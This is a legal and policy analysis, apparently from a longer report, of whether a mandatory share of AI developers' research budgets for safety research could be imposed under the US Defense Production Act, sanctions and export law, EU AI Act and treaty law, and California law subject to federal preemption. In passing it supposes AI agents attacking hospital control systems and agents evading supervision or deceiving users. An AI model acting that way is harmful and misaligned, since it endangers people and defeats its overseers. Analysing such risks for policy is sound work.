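Title III is a better fit for safety research, though not for imposing a compulsory share on developers. Section 302 allows loans for "the development of technological processes", including loans to non-profit research corporations. Section 303 allows purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies that build up industrial capabilities essential to defence. A president could use these powers to fund laboratories that test frontier models, or to buy security tools that developers have no commercial reason to build.

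Spending more than $50m under section 303 on one shortage normally requires an act of Congress, but a president can waive this rule in a national emergency or to avert a shortage that would severely harm national defence. Trump waived it in each of a series of energy decisions in April 2026. The amount Congress has appropriated is a tighter limit. Its 2025 budget package provided $1bn, less than Developer A's shortfall for one year. Up to $592m of that is already committed to the energy projects described in Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4bn for the 2027 financial year, but mostly for areas such as minerals, chemicals and munitions.

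An agency could try to make the funding conditional on a minimum level of spending on safety research. For example, it might offer Developer A $500m for a secure testing facility on condition that the whole company met the 10% share. The terms would bind the company only if it signed, and they would be subject to the same limits as any other subsidy condition. The government has already interpreted section 303 broadly. In July 2025, the Pentagon used it to buy $400m of shares in MP Materials, a mining company, although the section contains no reference to buying shares. The DPA Modernization Act, a House bill, would keep the government's stake in any company below 15%.

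### Section 705: compelled information

The government has used the Act on AI developers once, when President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on section 705, which lets the president demand information "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can meet defence needs.

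In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports regular. A company planning such a training run within six months would have had to notify the department every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, and no court had ruled on whether section 705 could support it. Rozenshtein thinks this history both hurts and helps Anthropic. The company would find it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but a power to ask questions does not make every other demand lawful.

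The government cannot use Section 705 to set a minimum for safety spending, because the section only lets it find out what Developer A spends. A mandatory survey could still help an agency justify a percentage by showing how much money, staff and computing power each developer devotes to safety research. The Commerce Department would need to tie the survey to defence, for instance by studying whether the country has enough researchers who can secure AI systems used by the military.

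The government would have to keep most of the answers confidential, so the survey would not put public pressure on developers with low shares. The maximum fine for refusing to answer is again $10,000, with up to a year in prison. The House bill would raise the fine to $100,000.

### Section 708: agreements between developers

Frontier developers might be willing to spend 10% on safety research if their rivals did too. But competitors that agree to limit other research risk a lawsuit under antitrust law, which bans agreements that restrict competition. Section 708 offers them a defence. If the president finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", officials can bring companies together to write a voluntary agreement. Companies that follow it can rely on the defence in court.

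A federal official must chair the meetings and keep a full transcript. The agreement needs approval from the attorney general, who must first consult the Federal Trade Commission and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Approval lasts up to five years.

Trump made the necessary finding for munitions makers in a memorandum dated 11 June 2026, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The aim is to let companies solve supply problems together. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible, said he had worked on the plan since around September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that preparation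 took nine months, so section 708 is not a quick way to respond to a crisis.

An AI version of the agreement could set a common 10% share, use one definition of qualifying research and let developers divide expensive projects between them. The attorney general would probably ask whether developers could share safety findings without agreeing on a percentage, which would restrict competition less. The agreement would bind only the companies that joined. If Developer A stayed out, it could keep its $1.2bn in capability research while its rivals moved money into safety research.

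### Sanctions law after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the legal basis for most American sanctions. It lets the president block or regulate transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest, once he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on imports from most countries.

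In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", but the majority concluded that these words do not grant the power to tax imports of any product, from any country, at any rate.

A government lawyer could make a similar argument for a floor. The statute also lets the president "direct and compel" the "use" of property in which a foreigner has an interest, and many AI developers have foreign investors. But an order to spend 10% of a company's research budget on safety would again derive a large domestic power from a few general words. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine. A foreign threat would also be hard to show, since a floor mostly addresses risks from models that American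 companies build.

The statute is more useful for narrow measures aimed at foreigners. In January 2024, the Commerce Department used it to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models. Regulating a foreign developer's use of American data centres is much closer to what Congress intended than regulating Developer A's research budget.

### Export controls as leverage

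Export-control law has had more effect on frontier developers than either emergency statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers shipments abroad and the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. The Commerce Department used export controls to issue the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable two of its models.

Officials could offer to lift such a hold if a company accepted a safety research floor. If the hold blocked a model that would earn Developer A $5bn a year, each week of delay would cost the company about $96m in sales. After five weeks, it would have lost about $480m, which is what complying with the floor costs per year in the earlier examples.

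This would be a weak legal basis for a floor, because Congress passed the export law to control what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals, which has little to do with a research share. But the law exempts most export decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a developer would have difficulty challenging the condition. It might also prefer to pay. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences, and neither sued, although the same law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. A floor based on such a deal lasts only while officials want it and the company needs something from them.

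### The June 2026 order and Youngstown

Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI avoids these legal problems because its scheme for giving the government early access to new models is voluntary. The president doesn't need an emergency statute to test a model that its developer has offered. Officials could also ask participants what share of their research budget goes to safety, but a developer could decline to answer or leave the scheme.

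If a president wanted to turn that request into an order, courts would start from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act still contained a requisition power at the time, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it. The Supreme Court ordered the government to return the mills. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion divided presidential actions into three categories, which courts still use:

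| Congress's position | The president's power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Congress has authorized the action | Strongest | A priority order for research that a developer already sells, or a section 705 survey |
| Congress has neither authorized nor prohibited it | Uncertain | A 10% floor ordered without relying on any statute |
| Congress has expressly or implicitly opposed it | Weakest | The same order after Congress has voted down a floor, or a new Title I contract after Title I expires |

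Congress has never voted on a minimum for safety research spending, so an order setting one might fall in the middle category, but the president would still need some constitutional power of his own. Truman lost even though he argued that he was keeping steel flowing to troops at war. A president would have more trouble showing that command of the armed forces extends to a software company's research budget.

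Congress can also move an order into the weakest category by considering and rejecting the idea. Several justices in *Youngstown* stressed that in 1947 Congress had turned down a proposal to allow seizures. If the next Congress voted down a research-share amendment and then passed the rest of the FRONTIER Act, a president who ordered the same share a month later would be in a position similar to Truman's.

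### A paid emergency order

The emergency order most likely to survive in court would buy research instead of imposing a percentage. Suppose AI agents break into the control systems of several hospitals. The secretary of homeland security determines in writing that research on preventing more attacks is necessary for national defence, which the executive branch's own rules require before an agency uses Title I. The president then signs an order:

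> (a) The Secretary of Commerce must place priority orders with frontier developers for research on preventing AI systems from attacking critical infrastructure. (b) Each order must state the questions to investigate, the reports to deliver, and a price that covers the developer's costs and a reasonable profit. (c) No order may last more than 12 months.

A paid order for safety research stays close to the ordinary use of Title I, because it has a customer, a price and a delivery date, and the research clearly protects critical infrastructure. The objection that the government is taking the company's property is also much weaker when the government pays. If Developer A received a $200m order and moved existing staff onto it, its safety share would rise from 4% to 5% within months, while a statute might take years. The exception for work that a company does only for itself would still be a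 risk, which the Commerce Department could reduce by amending its regulations or by starting with developers that already sell research.

The order would produce only the research the government paid for. To bring Developer A up to 10%, the government would have to spend another $1bn a year, and it would also have to cover the shortfall of every other developer below the floor. Much safety research takes several years, but Congress has recently renewed the Act for only months at a time. Researchers might reasonably hesitate to join a project whose legal basis could lapse during a budget dispute.

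The risk of abuse is at least as serious. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have expanded the meaning of national defence and turned the Act into a general tool for subsidizing favoured industries. The recent energy awards support his argument. In the weeks before the November 2026 elections, officials announced a $42m award for a pipeline backed by a Republican congressman in a toss-up race. Vice President JD Vance announced help for a Texas oil refinery while campaigning for the party's Senate candidate. A president with similar discretion over safety research could give paid orders to friendly developers and disruptive orders to critics.

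A president could also use the same power against safety, as the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic showed. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), said that Congress had not passed the Act to let officials "extort American companies". She and Senator Andy Kim warned that using the Act this way would destroy the bipartisan support it depends on. If courts accepted a broad reading of Title I to uphold a safety research order, the next administration could cite that ruling when ordering a developer to weaken its safeguards.

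The DPA Modernization Act would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by August it had no Senate counterpart. The new limit would probably not stop a determined president, who can declare a national emergency without Congress's approval.

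## Imposing the floor through European Union law

The European Union's AI Act already regulates the companies that a safety research floor would cover. It places extra duties on providers (its term for developers) of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate others.

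*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires these providers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect each model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. They can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice drawn up under Article 56. A provider that does not follow an approved code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

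According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent infringement, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The maximum for Developer A would be $1.2bn, the same as its shortfall. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a provider at least 21 days to answer the European Commission's preliminary findings. It also lets the Commission keep a model off the market, even before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. But the Commission needs initial evidence of an infringement to do this, and spending only 4% of a research budget on safety does not infringe the Act.

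### What "appropriate resources" means

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for models with systemic risk, comes closest to setting a research floor. Under Measure 8.2, a signatory's management must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. These resources must be "appropriate" for the risks of the company's models, and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating those risks.

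This standard sets neither a percentage for safety spending nor a base for calculating one. If Developer A's risk managers need $150m a year to do their work properly and the company gives them that amount, it meets the standard while spending 4% of its research budget on safety. A rival could spend 12%, mostly on long-term research, and still breach the standard by giving the people who test its current models too few chips.

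An appendix to the chapter requires adequate computing budgets, staffing and engineering support for evaluation teams. It gives a number only for time, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The Commission could use these provisions against a company whose evaluators could not finish their tests, but it could not use them to require a 10% share.

### Whether the Commission could add a number itself

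The Commission could publish guidance stating that it considers 10% appropriate, but guidance does not bind the Court, and Developer A would reply that its research budget is weak evidence of what its current models require. A revised code could include the 10% figure, but signing the code is voluntary, and a company that disliked the change could withdraw and prove compliance another way.

Article 56 also lets the Commission give a code general validity throughout the EU, but only to implement duties the Act already contains. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court annulled implementing rules because they contained political choices that belonged to the legislature. An order to redirect $1.2bn of a company's research would probably meet the same objection.

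The Commission's power to amend parts of the Act is also too narrow. The European Commission's *Article 53* page shows that the Commission can update the annexes on technical documentation. It might use this power to make providers describe the safety research behind a particular model, but a company's whole research budget is not documentation of a model.

The most promising existing power is in Article 93. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk. The developer can offer commitments in response, and the Commission can make them binding. For example, Developer A could offer to spend an extra $200m on stopping its agents from evading supervision. If it broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen the case and fine the company. This would work for one company and one risk, but could not be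 used to impose a common percentage on the industry.

Much of the research a floor is meant to fund also falls outside the Act. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the Act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. A general floor therefore needs new legislation.

### Article 114 and the tobacco ruling

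The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. The obvious basis for a floor is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that bring national rules closer together to improve the internal market. Article 114 is also the main basis of the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council adopt such laws jointly. Ministers from the member states vote in the Council by qualified majority, so no single country has a veto.

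The limits of this power come from the *Tobacco Advertising* judgment of 2000, in which Germany challenged an EU ban on nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The court held that the internal-market article (then numbered 100a) does not give the EU a general power to regulate the market. A law based on the article must genuinely aim to improve how the market works. It can prevent future obstacles to trade between member states, but only if those obstacles are likely. If the law meets these conditions, protecting public health can be a decisive reason for its content.

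The European Court of Justice annulled the tobacco advertising directive. According to the Court's press release, banning advertisements on posters, parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade in those products. The directive also did not guarantee that products complying with its rules could circulate freely, and the distortions of competition it was supposed to remove were too small to justify it. In 2003 the EU passed a narrower ban covering media that cross borders, such as newspapers and radio, and the Court upheld it.

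A floor has a similar weakness. Article 114 concerns differences between national laws, and no member state appears to require developers to spend a minimum share on safety research, so there are no conflicting national floors to replace. The legislature could argue that Developer A gains an unfair advantage over a rival that spends 10%, but that advantage comes from the companies' own choices rather than from differences between national laws.

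In *Vodafone* (2010), the Court upheld EU caps on the price of using a mobile phone abroad, partly because governments under public pressure would probably have introduced differing price controls of their own. The case for a common floor would likewise be much stronger if, for example, France proposed a 5% floor and Germany proposed a 15% floor with a different definition of safety research.

The drafter can also add the floor to the AI Act instead of passing a separate law. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), on firearms, the Court judged the legal basis of an amendment together with the law it amended. The AI Act already creates common rules for frontier models, so a floor could count as an update to them. It might read:

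> (1) A provider of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk whose corporate group spends more than €1bn a year on AI research shall spend at least 10% of that amount on qualifying research.
>
> (2) No Member State may restrict a compliant provider's models because of the provider's research spending, or require a higher percentage.

Paragraph (2) supplies the free-movement guarantee that the tobacco directive lacked. The base in paragraph (1) should expressly include research on unreleased models, because the Act excludes such research. The €1bn threshold would limit the duty to a small group of companies. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but warned that the FLOP threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

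### Why the other treaty articles fit badly

The treaty's research articles (179 to 190) mainly let the EU fund research and coordinate national programmes, so they would support a €1bn grant programme for AI safety much more easily than a spending floor imposed on private companies. Article 173, on industrial policy, expressly rules out harmonizing national laws.

Article 352 lets the EU pursue an objective when the treaties give it no specific power to do so. All member states must agree and Parliament must consent, so one government could block the floor. The EU also cannot use the article to harmonize national laws in areas where the treaties exclude harmonization.

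A tax on the shortfall would need yet another legal basis, because Article 114 does not cover taxation. EU tax laws also generally require unanimity. The drafter should therefore enforce the floor with ordinary fines.

### Proportionality step by step

Even with a valid legal basis, an EU law must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose burdens out of proportion to its benefits. The Court gives the legislature wide discretion over complex technical and economic choices and usually intervenes only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

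**Suitability.** In *Afton Chemical* (2010), the maker of a manganese fuel additive challenged an EU limit on how much of it petrol could contain. The Court upheld the limit even though the science on the additive's health effects was incomplete, because the legislature can take precautions when a risk is uncertain but the potential harm is serious. The EU could similarly impose the floor before anyone has measured how much each extra euro of safety research reduces catastrophic risk. It would still have to show a plausible connection between the required spending and lower risk, which it could not do if Developer A could reach 10% by relabelling product work.

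**Necessity.** If two measures would work equally well, the legislature must choose the one that restricts companies less. In *Philip Morris* (2016), tobacco companies challenged an EU ban on menthol cigarettes and suggested age limits and information campaigns instead. The Court upheld the ban, since these measures would not have reduced the appeal of the flavour to people starting to smoke. Developer A's lawyers would propose alternatives of their own:

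| Less restrictive alternative | Reason to prefer it | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing each developer's safety share | It costs little and leaves the choice to the company | Publicity may not lead to any extra research |
| Stricter testing under Article 55 | It deals with the risks of an actual model | It does not produce safety methods for future models |
| Ordering particular studies | The company pays only to fill a known gap | The regulator may not know which questions to ask |
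| Public grants for safety research | Taxpayers bear the cost | Outside researchers may lack access to unreleased models |
| A 5% floor | It costs the company much less | The higher share has to produce enough additional safety |

The 5% floor is probably the hardest alternative to argue against. It would leave Developer A only $200m short. On the same assumptions as before, complying would cost it $80m a year, compared with $480m under a 10% floor. To justify the 10% floor, the legislature would need to explain what it expects from the additional $1bn of research.

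**Balance of costs and benefits.** The $480m is 1.2% of Developer A's revenue, which is a large burden but unlikely to be excessive if the law addresses a credible risk of catastrophe. The price caps in *Vodafone* were temporary, which helped the EU's case. A floor would be easier to defend if it expired after five years unless the legislature renewed it, or if it rose from 5% to 10% as the supply of qualified researchers grew.

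The Court does check that the legislature considered the relevant facts. In *Spain v Council* (2006), it annulled a support scheme for cotton growers under which 35% of the aid depended on growing cotton. The EU institutions had studied whether cotton would remain profitable but had left out some labour costs, so they could not show that they had properly exercised their discretion. Before choosing 10%, the Commission should therefore carry out the kind of survey a US agency would need, and include the cost of computing time. It does not have to prove that 10% is the best figure.

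### Business, property and scientific freedom

A developer could also rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under Article 52, the EU can limit most Charter rights by law if the limit is proportionate and leaves their essence intact, so much of the argument would repeat the steps above.

Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster with exclusive football rights objected to a rule that made it give other channels short extracts for little more than the cost of access. The Court upheld the rule and observed that governments may intervene in this freedom in a broad range of ways. Under a floor, Developer A would still choose its products, prices and customers, and would control the 90% of its research budget that the floor does not reserve.

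A claim under Article 17, which protects property, looks weak because the developer would keep the results of the research it paid for, including any patents. The claim would be stronger if the law made the company hand the $1.2bn to a public fund or give its findings to competitors.

The outcome of the claim under Article 13 is harder to predict. This article provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", and the Court has had few chances to apply it to companies. A floor that lets Developer A choose among many safety projects interferes less with that freedom than one under which officials choose the experiments. The law should also never require a particular conclusion, because an order to study whether models deceive their users is easier to defend than an order to show that they do.

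### Spain's rule on film funding

The closest European precedent is a Spanish law that made television companies spend part of their revenue on films. Broadcasters that showed films less than seven years old had to spend at least 5% of the previous year's operating revenue on funding European cinema and television films before production. At least 60% of this money, or 3% of revenue, had to go to films in one of Spain's official languages. The law used the revenue figure in each broadcaster's audited accounts.

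UTECA, an association of commercial broadcasters, challenged the rule in Spain's Supreme Court, which asked the European Court of Justice for a ruling. The court examined the two percentages separately in *Unión de Televisiones Comerciales Asociadas (UTECA) v Administración General del Estado* (2009).

The Court first considered Spain's 5% duty. The EU's broadcasting directive set only minimum rules, so Spain could add stricter ones if it respected free movement within the EU. The Court found nothing in the case documents to show that the duty restricted free movement in practice.

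The language quota did restrict it, because the quota favoured producers working in Spain's languages. But protecting those languages was a legitimate reason, and nothing in the documents suggested that 3% of revenue was disproportionate. The Commission had objected that the rule did not test whether a film was cultural. The Court replied that language and culture are linked, and added that the Commission could not say what the test should be.

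The broadcasters also lost under the EU's state aid rules, which restrict government subsidies to particular businesses. Film producers benefited, but the money came from broadcasters under a general law and did not pass through the state or a body it had designated.

Developer A's figures happen to match these. Its 10% floor is $2bn, or 5% of its revenue, and its shortfall is 3%. *UTECA* therefore suggests that a duty of this size is not disproportionate in itself. It also supports calculating the duty from audited accounts and letting companies choose their own projects within a legal definition.

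Other parts of the ruling do not carry over. The Court reviewed a national law, so it did not consider whether Article 114 would support an EU floor. It also did not rule on the Charter rights to business, property or scientific freedom. Its finding on the 5% duty rested on the documents before it, and a frontier developer would submit far more evidence of harm. The broadcasters received films they could show, which was close to their ordinary business, while some safety research may never help Developer A sell anything. Finally, EU broadcasting law expressly mentioned obligations to invest in European production as a legitimate tool, but the AI Act contains no similar statement about safety research.

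A government could instead collect the money and distribute it. In 2022, the Court accepted a Portuguese charge on pay-television operators that finances film and audiovisual works (Pekic, 2022, *Court*). But payments from a state fund to selected AI companies could count as state aid, which the Spanish design avoided.

### Whether a member state could act alone

The Spanish precedent might encourage a government to pass its own floor without waiting for the other 26 member states. The AI Act makes this difficult because it goes further than the minimum rules in *UTECA*. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it expressly allows them to.

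A government could answer that the Act excludes research done before a model reaches the market and leaves it to national law. That argument is reasonable for a duty that applies to laboratories whether or not they sell anything. It is much weaker if the penalty for a shortfall is a ban on selling models, because the national law would then restrict the market the Act is meant to keep open.

A national floor would also have trouble reaching companies based elsewhere in the EU. In *Google Ireland* (2023), the Court held that Austria could not impose general duties on online platforms based in Ireland, because EU law on online services leaves most regulation to a company's home country. An AI developer that serves Austrian customers from Dublin could make the same argument. EU law now makes an explicit exception for film funding but not for AI research. Under that exception, France requires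 large foreign streaming services to invest at least 20% of their French revenue in production.

A member state has more freedom to pay for safety research itself, or to make it a condition of public contracts and subsidies, as long as it follows EU rules on procurement and state aid. Ireland could also regulate the developers established there, but they might then move to another member state.

### Developers outside Europe and trade law

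An EU floor would apply to Developer A even if it kept its headquarters and researchers in California, because the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The company would object that an EU law should not direct $20bn of research done mostly in the United States.

The Court rejected a similar objection in *Air Transport Association of America* (2011). Airlines had to hold permits for all the emissions of any flight landing in or leaving the EU, including those outside European airspace. The Court held that the EU could make this a condition of using its airports. The EU could likewise make a floor a condition of access to its market, although a research budget is less closely connected to a sale than a flight is to the airport it uses.

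The airlines' case also shows that foreign governments may resist EU rules that apply to their companies. China told its airlines not to take part, and the US Congress authorized the government to forbid American airlines from complying. The EU then limited the scheme mostly to flights within Europe.

The legislature could reduce the conflict by applying the floor only to the EU share of a developer's research budget. Suppose Developer A earns a fifth of its revenue, $8bn, in the EU. A fifth of its research budget is $4bn, so a 10% floor would be $400m. If all of its $0.8bn of safety research counted, it would already comply. If only a fifth counted, it would have $160m and a shortfall of $240m. This second version is easier to defend than a floor on the whole budget, but it would produce only a fifth as much additional research.

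Developer A would probably comply with either version. At a 30% profit margin, its EU sales earn it $2.4bn a year, five times the $480m cost of meeting the full floor.

The United States could still challenge the floor under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, in which the EU promised to treat foreign suppliers of computer services no worse than its own. The floor would apply to every company above the threshold, but a €1bn threshold might cover several American developers while leaving out Mistral AI and all other European ones. The EU would have to justify the threshold by the risks that large developers create. It should also count research done anywhere in the world toward the floor, because crediting only research done in Europe would invite a claim of discrimination.

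The agreement allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, but the EU would again have to answer arguments that less restrictive alternatives exist. The WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019, so a case could remain unresolved for years. The United States could respond more quickly under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign rules that unreasonably burden American commerce. The Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs does not remove this power.

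## Whether a US state could impose a floor

California may vote on a safety research floor before Congress or the European Union does. In October 2026, State Senator Josh Becker announced the Frontier AI Safety Act, a bill that would set a required percentage for safety research. According to KALW, it would also make major AI developers report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification.

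Becker's bill has no number or official text yet because legislators cannot introduce new bills until 7 December. KALW's report gives no percentage, size threshold or penalty. The word "investments" suggests he would measure the share in money, not computing power or staff. If the legislature passes the bill on its usual timetable, in the autumn of 2027, the law would normally take effect in January 2028.

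### What California and New York already require

Besides transparency and incident reports, California's SB 53 requires large developers to implement and publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Developers have 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The law covers only very large harms, which CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026) lists as 50 or more deaths, the release of chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1bn in theft or damage. If Becker uses this definition, most research on bias or privacy will not count towards his floor.

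New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote it, built on SB 53, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The RAISE Act imposes duties similar to SB 53's but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to devote a set share of their resources to safety research.

On 18 November, California published recommendations for stronger AI rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. It does not include a research share, and none of the proposals is currently binding.

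Jefferson Public Radio reports on a recommendation to require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This would make a floor easier to administer. To produce that figure, Developer A would have to sort its computing jobs by purpose, and it could use the same records to measure its safety research.

The legislature may also be receptive to Becker's bill. At an October hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of AI bills (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, neither of which involves research spending.

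### How federal law displaces state law

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. This can happen in three ways.

Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Legal disputes are then mostly about what the statute's wording covers.

Field preemption occurs when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state regulation. Nuclear safety is the classic example. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court still upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants, because the state's reason was the cost of unsolved waste disposal, not the danger of radiation. California could not easily find a similar non-safety reason for a law that requires safety research.

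Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law gets in the way of what Congress wanted to achieve. If Congress set a 5% floor and California a 10% floor, Developer A could obey both by spending 10%. But if a federal agency had deliberately chosen 5% because it thought a higher share would slow useful research too much, California's floor would undo that choice. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), when it blocked a state-law claim that would have required airbags where federal rules let carmakers choose among several safety systems.

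Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute that could displace a state floor in any of these ways. The voluntary accord of September 2026 is not law, so it does not affect state legislation.

### What the December 2025 order can do

President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but it did not suspend any state law. It could not have done so, because an executive order directs federal officials and can displace a state statute only if Congress has given the president that power, which it has not done for AI. Trump also told his advisers to draft a preemption bill, which he would not have needed if the order could override state laws.

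The order therefore relies on lawsuits and money. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, or are otherwise unlawful. The federal regulations argument would be weak against Becker's bill because no existing federal regulation governs research budgets. The interstate commerce argument is more serious, but developers could already make it themselves, so the task force adds lawyers but no new legal claim. In June, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the administration's preemption push as "stalled in the courts".

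The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5bn broadband programme from states with "onerous" AI laws. The department was supposed to identify those laws by 11 March but had not published its evaluation by June. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order.

Congress can attach conditions to money for states if the conditions are clear, relate to the purpose of the spending, and are not coercive. In *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the health insurance case, the Court found it coercive to threaten states with losing more than 10% of their total budgets. California's original share of the broadband money was about $1.9bn, well under 1% of its annual budget, so a coercion argument would probably fail.

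California's better argument is that Congress never made broadband money depend on AI policy. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the president could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authority from Congress. The broadband statute gives the Commerce Department some discretion over the money, so the government would argue that it has that authority here. Even if the government won, Becker's law would remain in force and Developer A would still owe its $1.2bn, unless legislators gave up the floor to keep the broadband money.

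### What the federal bills would displace

Only Congress could remove the states' power outright, and so far it has not done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt to block state regulation, through the annual defence bill, also failed. The current proposals are narrower, and their effect on a research floor depends on their wording.

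The **Great American AI Act**, a June 2026 draft and the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, would preempt state laws that specifically regulate how developers build AI models, but leave states free to regulate how people use them. Saxena describes the preemption clause as covering what a developer does before deployment. The clause would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

A research floor would probably not survive this clause. California could argue that requiring a share of spending does not dictate how a model is built, but safety research is a large part of the work done before deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the clause could displace even the existing frontier laws, which mostly require disclosure. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed,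 but harmful on balance because of its preemption.

The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills, but the broad clause could return. Transformer reported that some senior Republicans thought it too narrow.

Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. A duty to spend 10% on research falls under none of these, so the bill would probably not block it.

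The other two parts of Becker's bill probably would not. The first area includes information about the "practices" a developer uses to reduce catastrophic risk, and safety research is arguably one of them. Making the report to the state confidential would not avoid the problem, because the text covers disclosure "to any State" as well as to the public. The second area includes any check by someone other than the developer on compliance with a requirement related to catastrophic risk. That would cover state inspectors as well as private auditors. California could therefore require Developer A to spend $2bn but have no routine way to find out whether it had.

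The state would still have some ways to check compliance. The bill exempts laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, so if an employee reported a shortfall, the attorney general could sue and obtain the company's records through ordinary court procedure. The bill also exempts state procurement rules, so California could write the floor, and perhaps the audit, into its own contracts for AI. The state began considering such conditions under Governor Newsom's order N-5-26.

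The word "new" could cause further litigation. A court would probably read it to mean obligations beyond those in the federal act. If it meant obligations created after the federal act, a California floor passed earlier would keep its audit requirement, but SB 53 would also survive, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office says that the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

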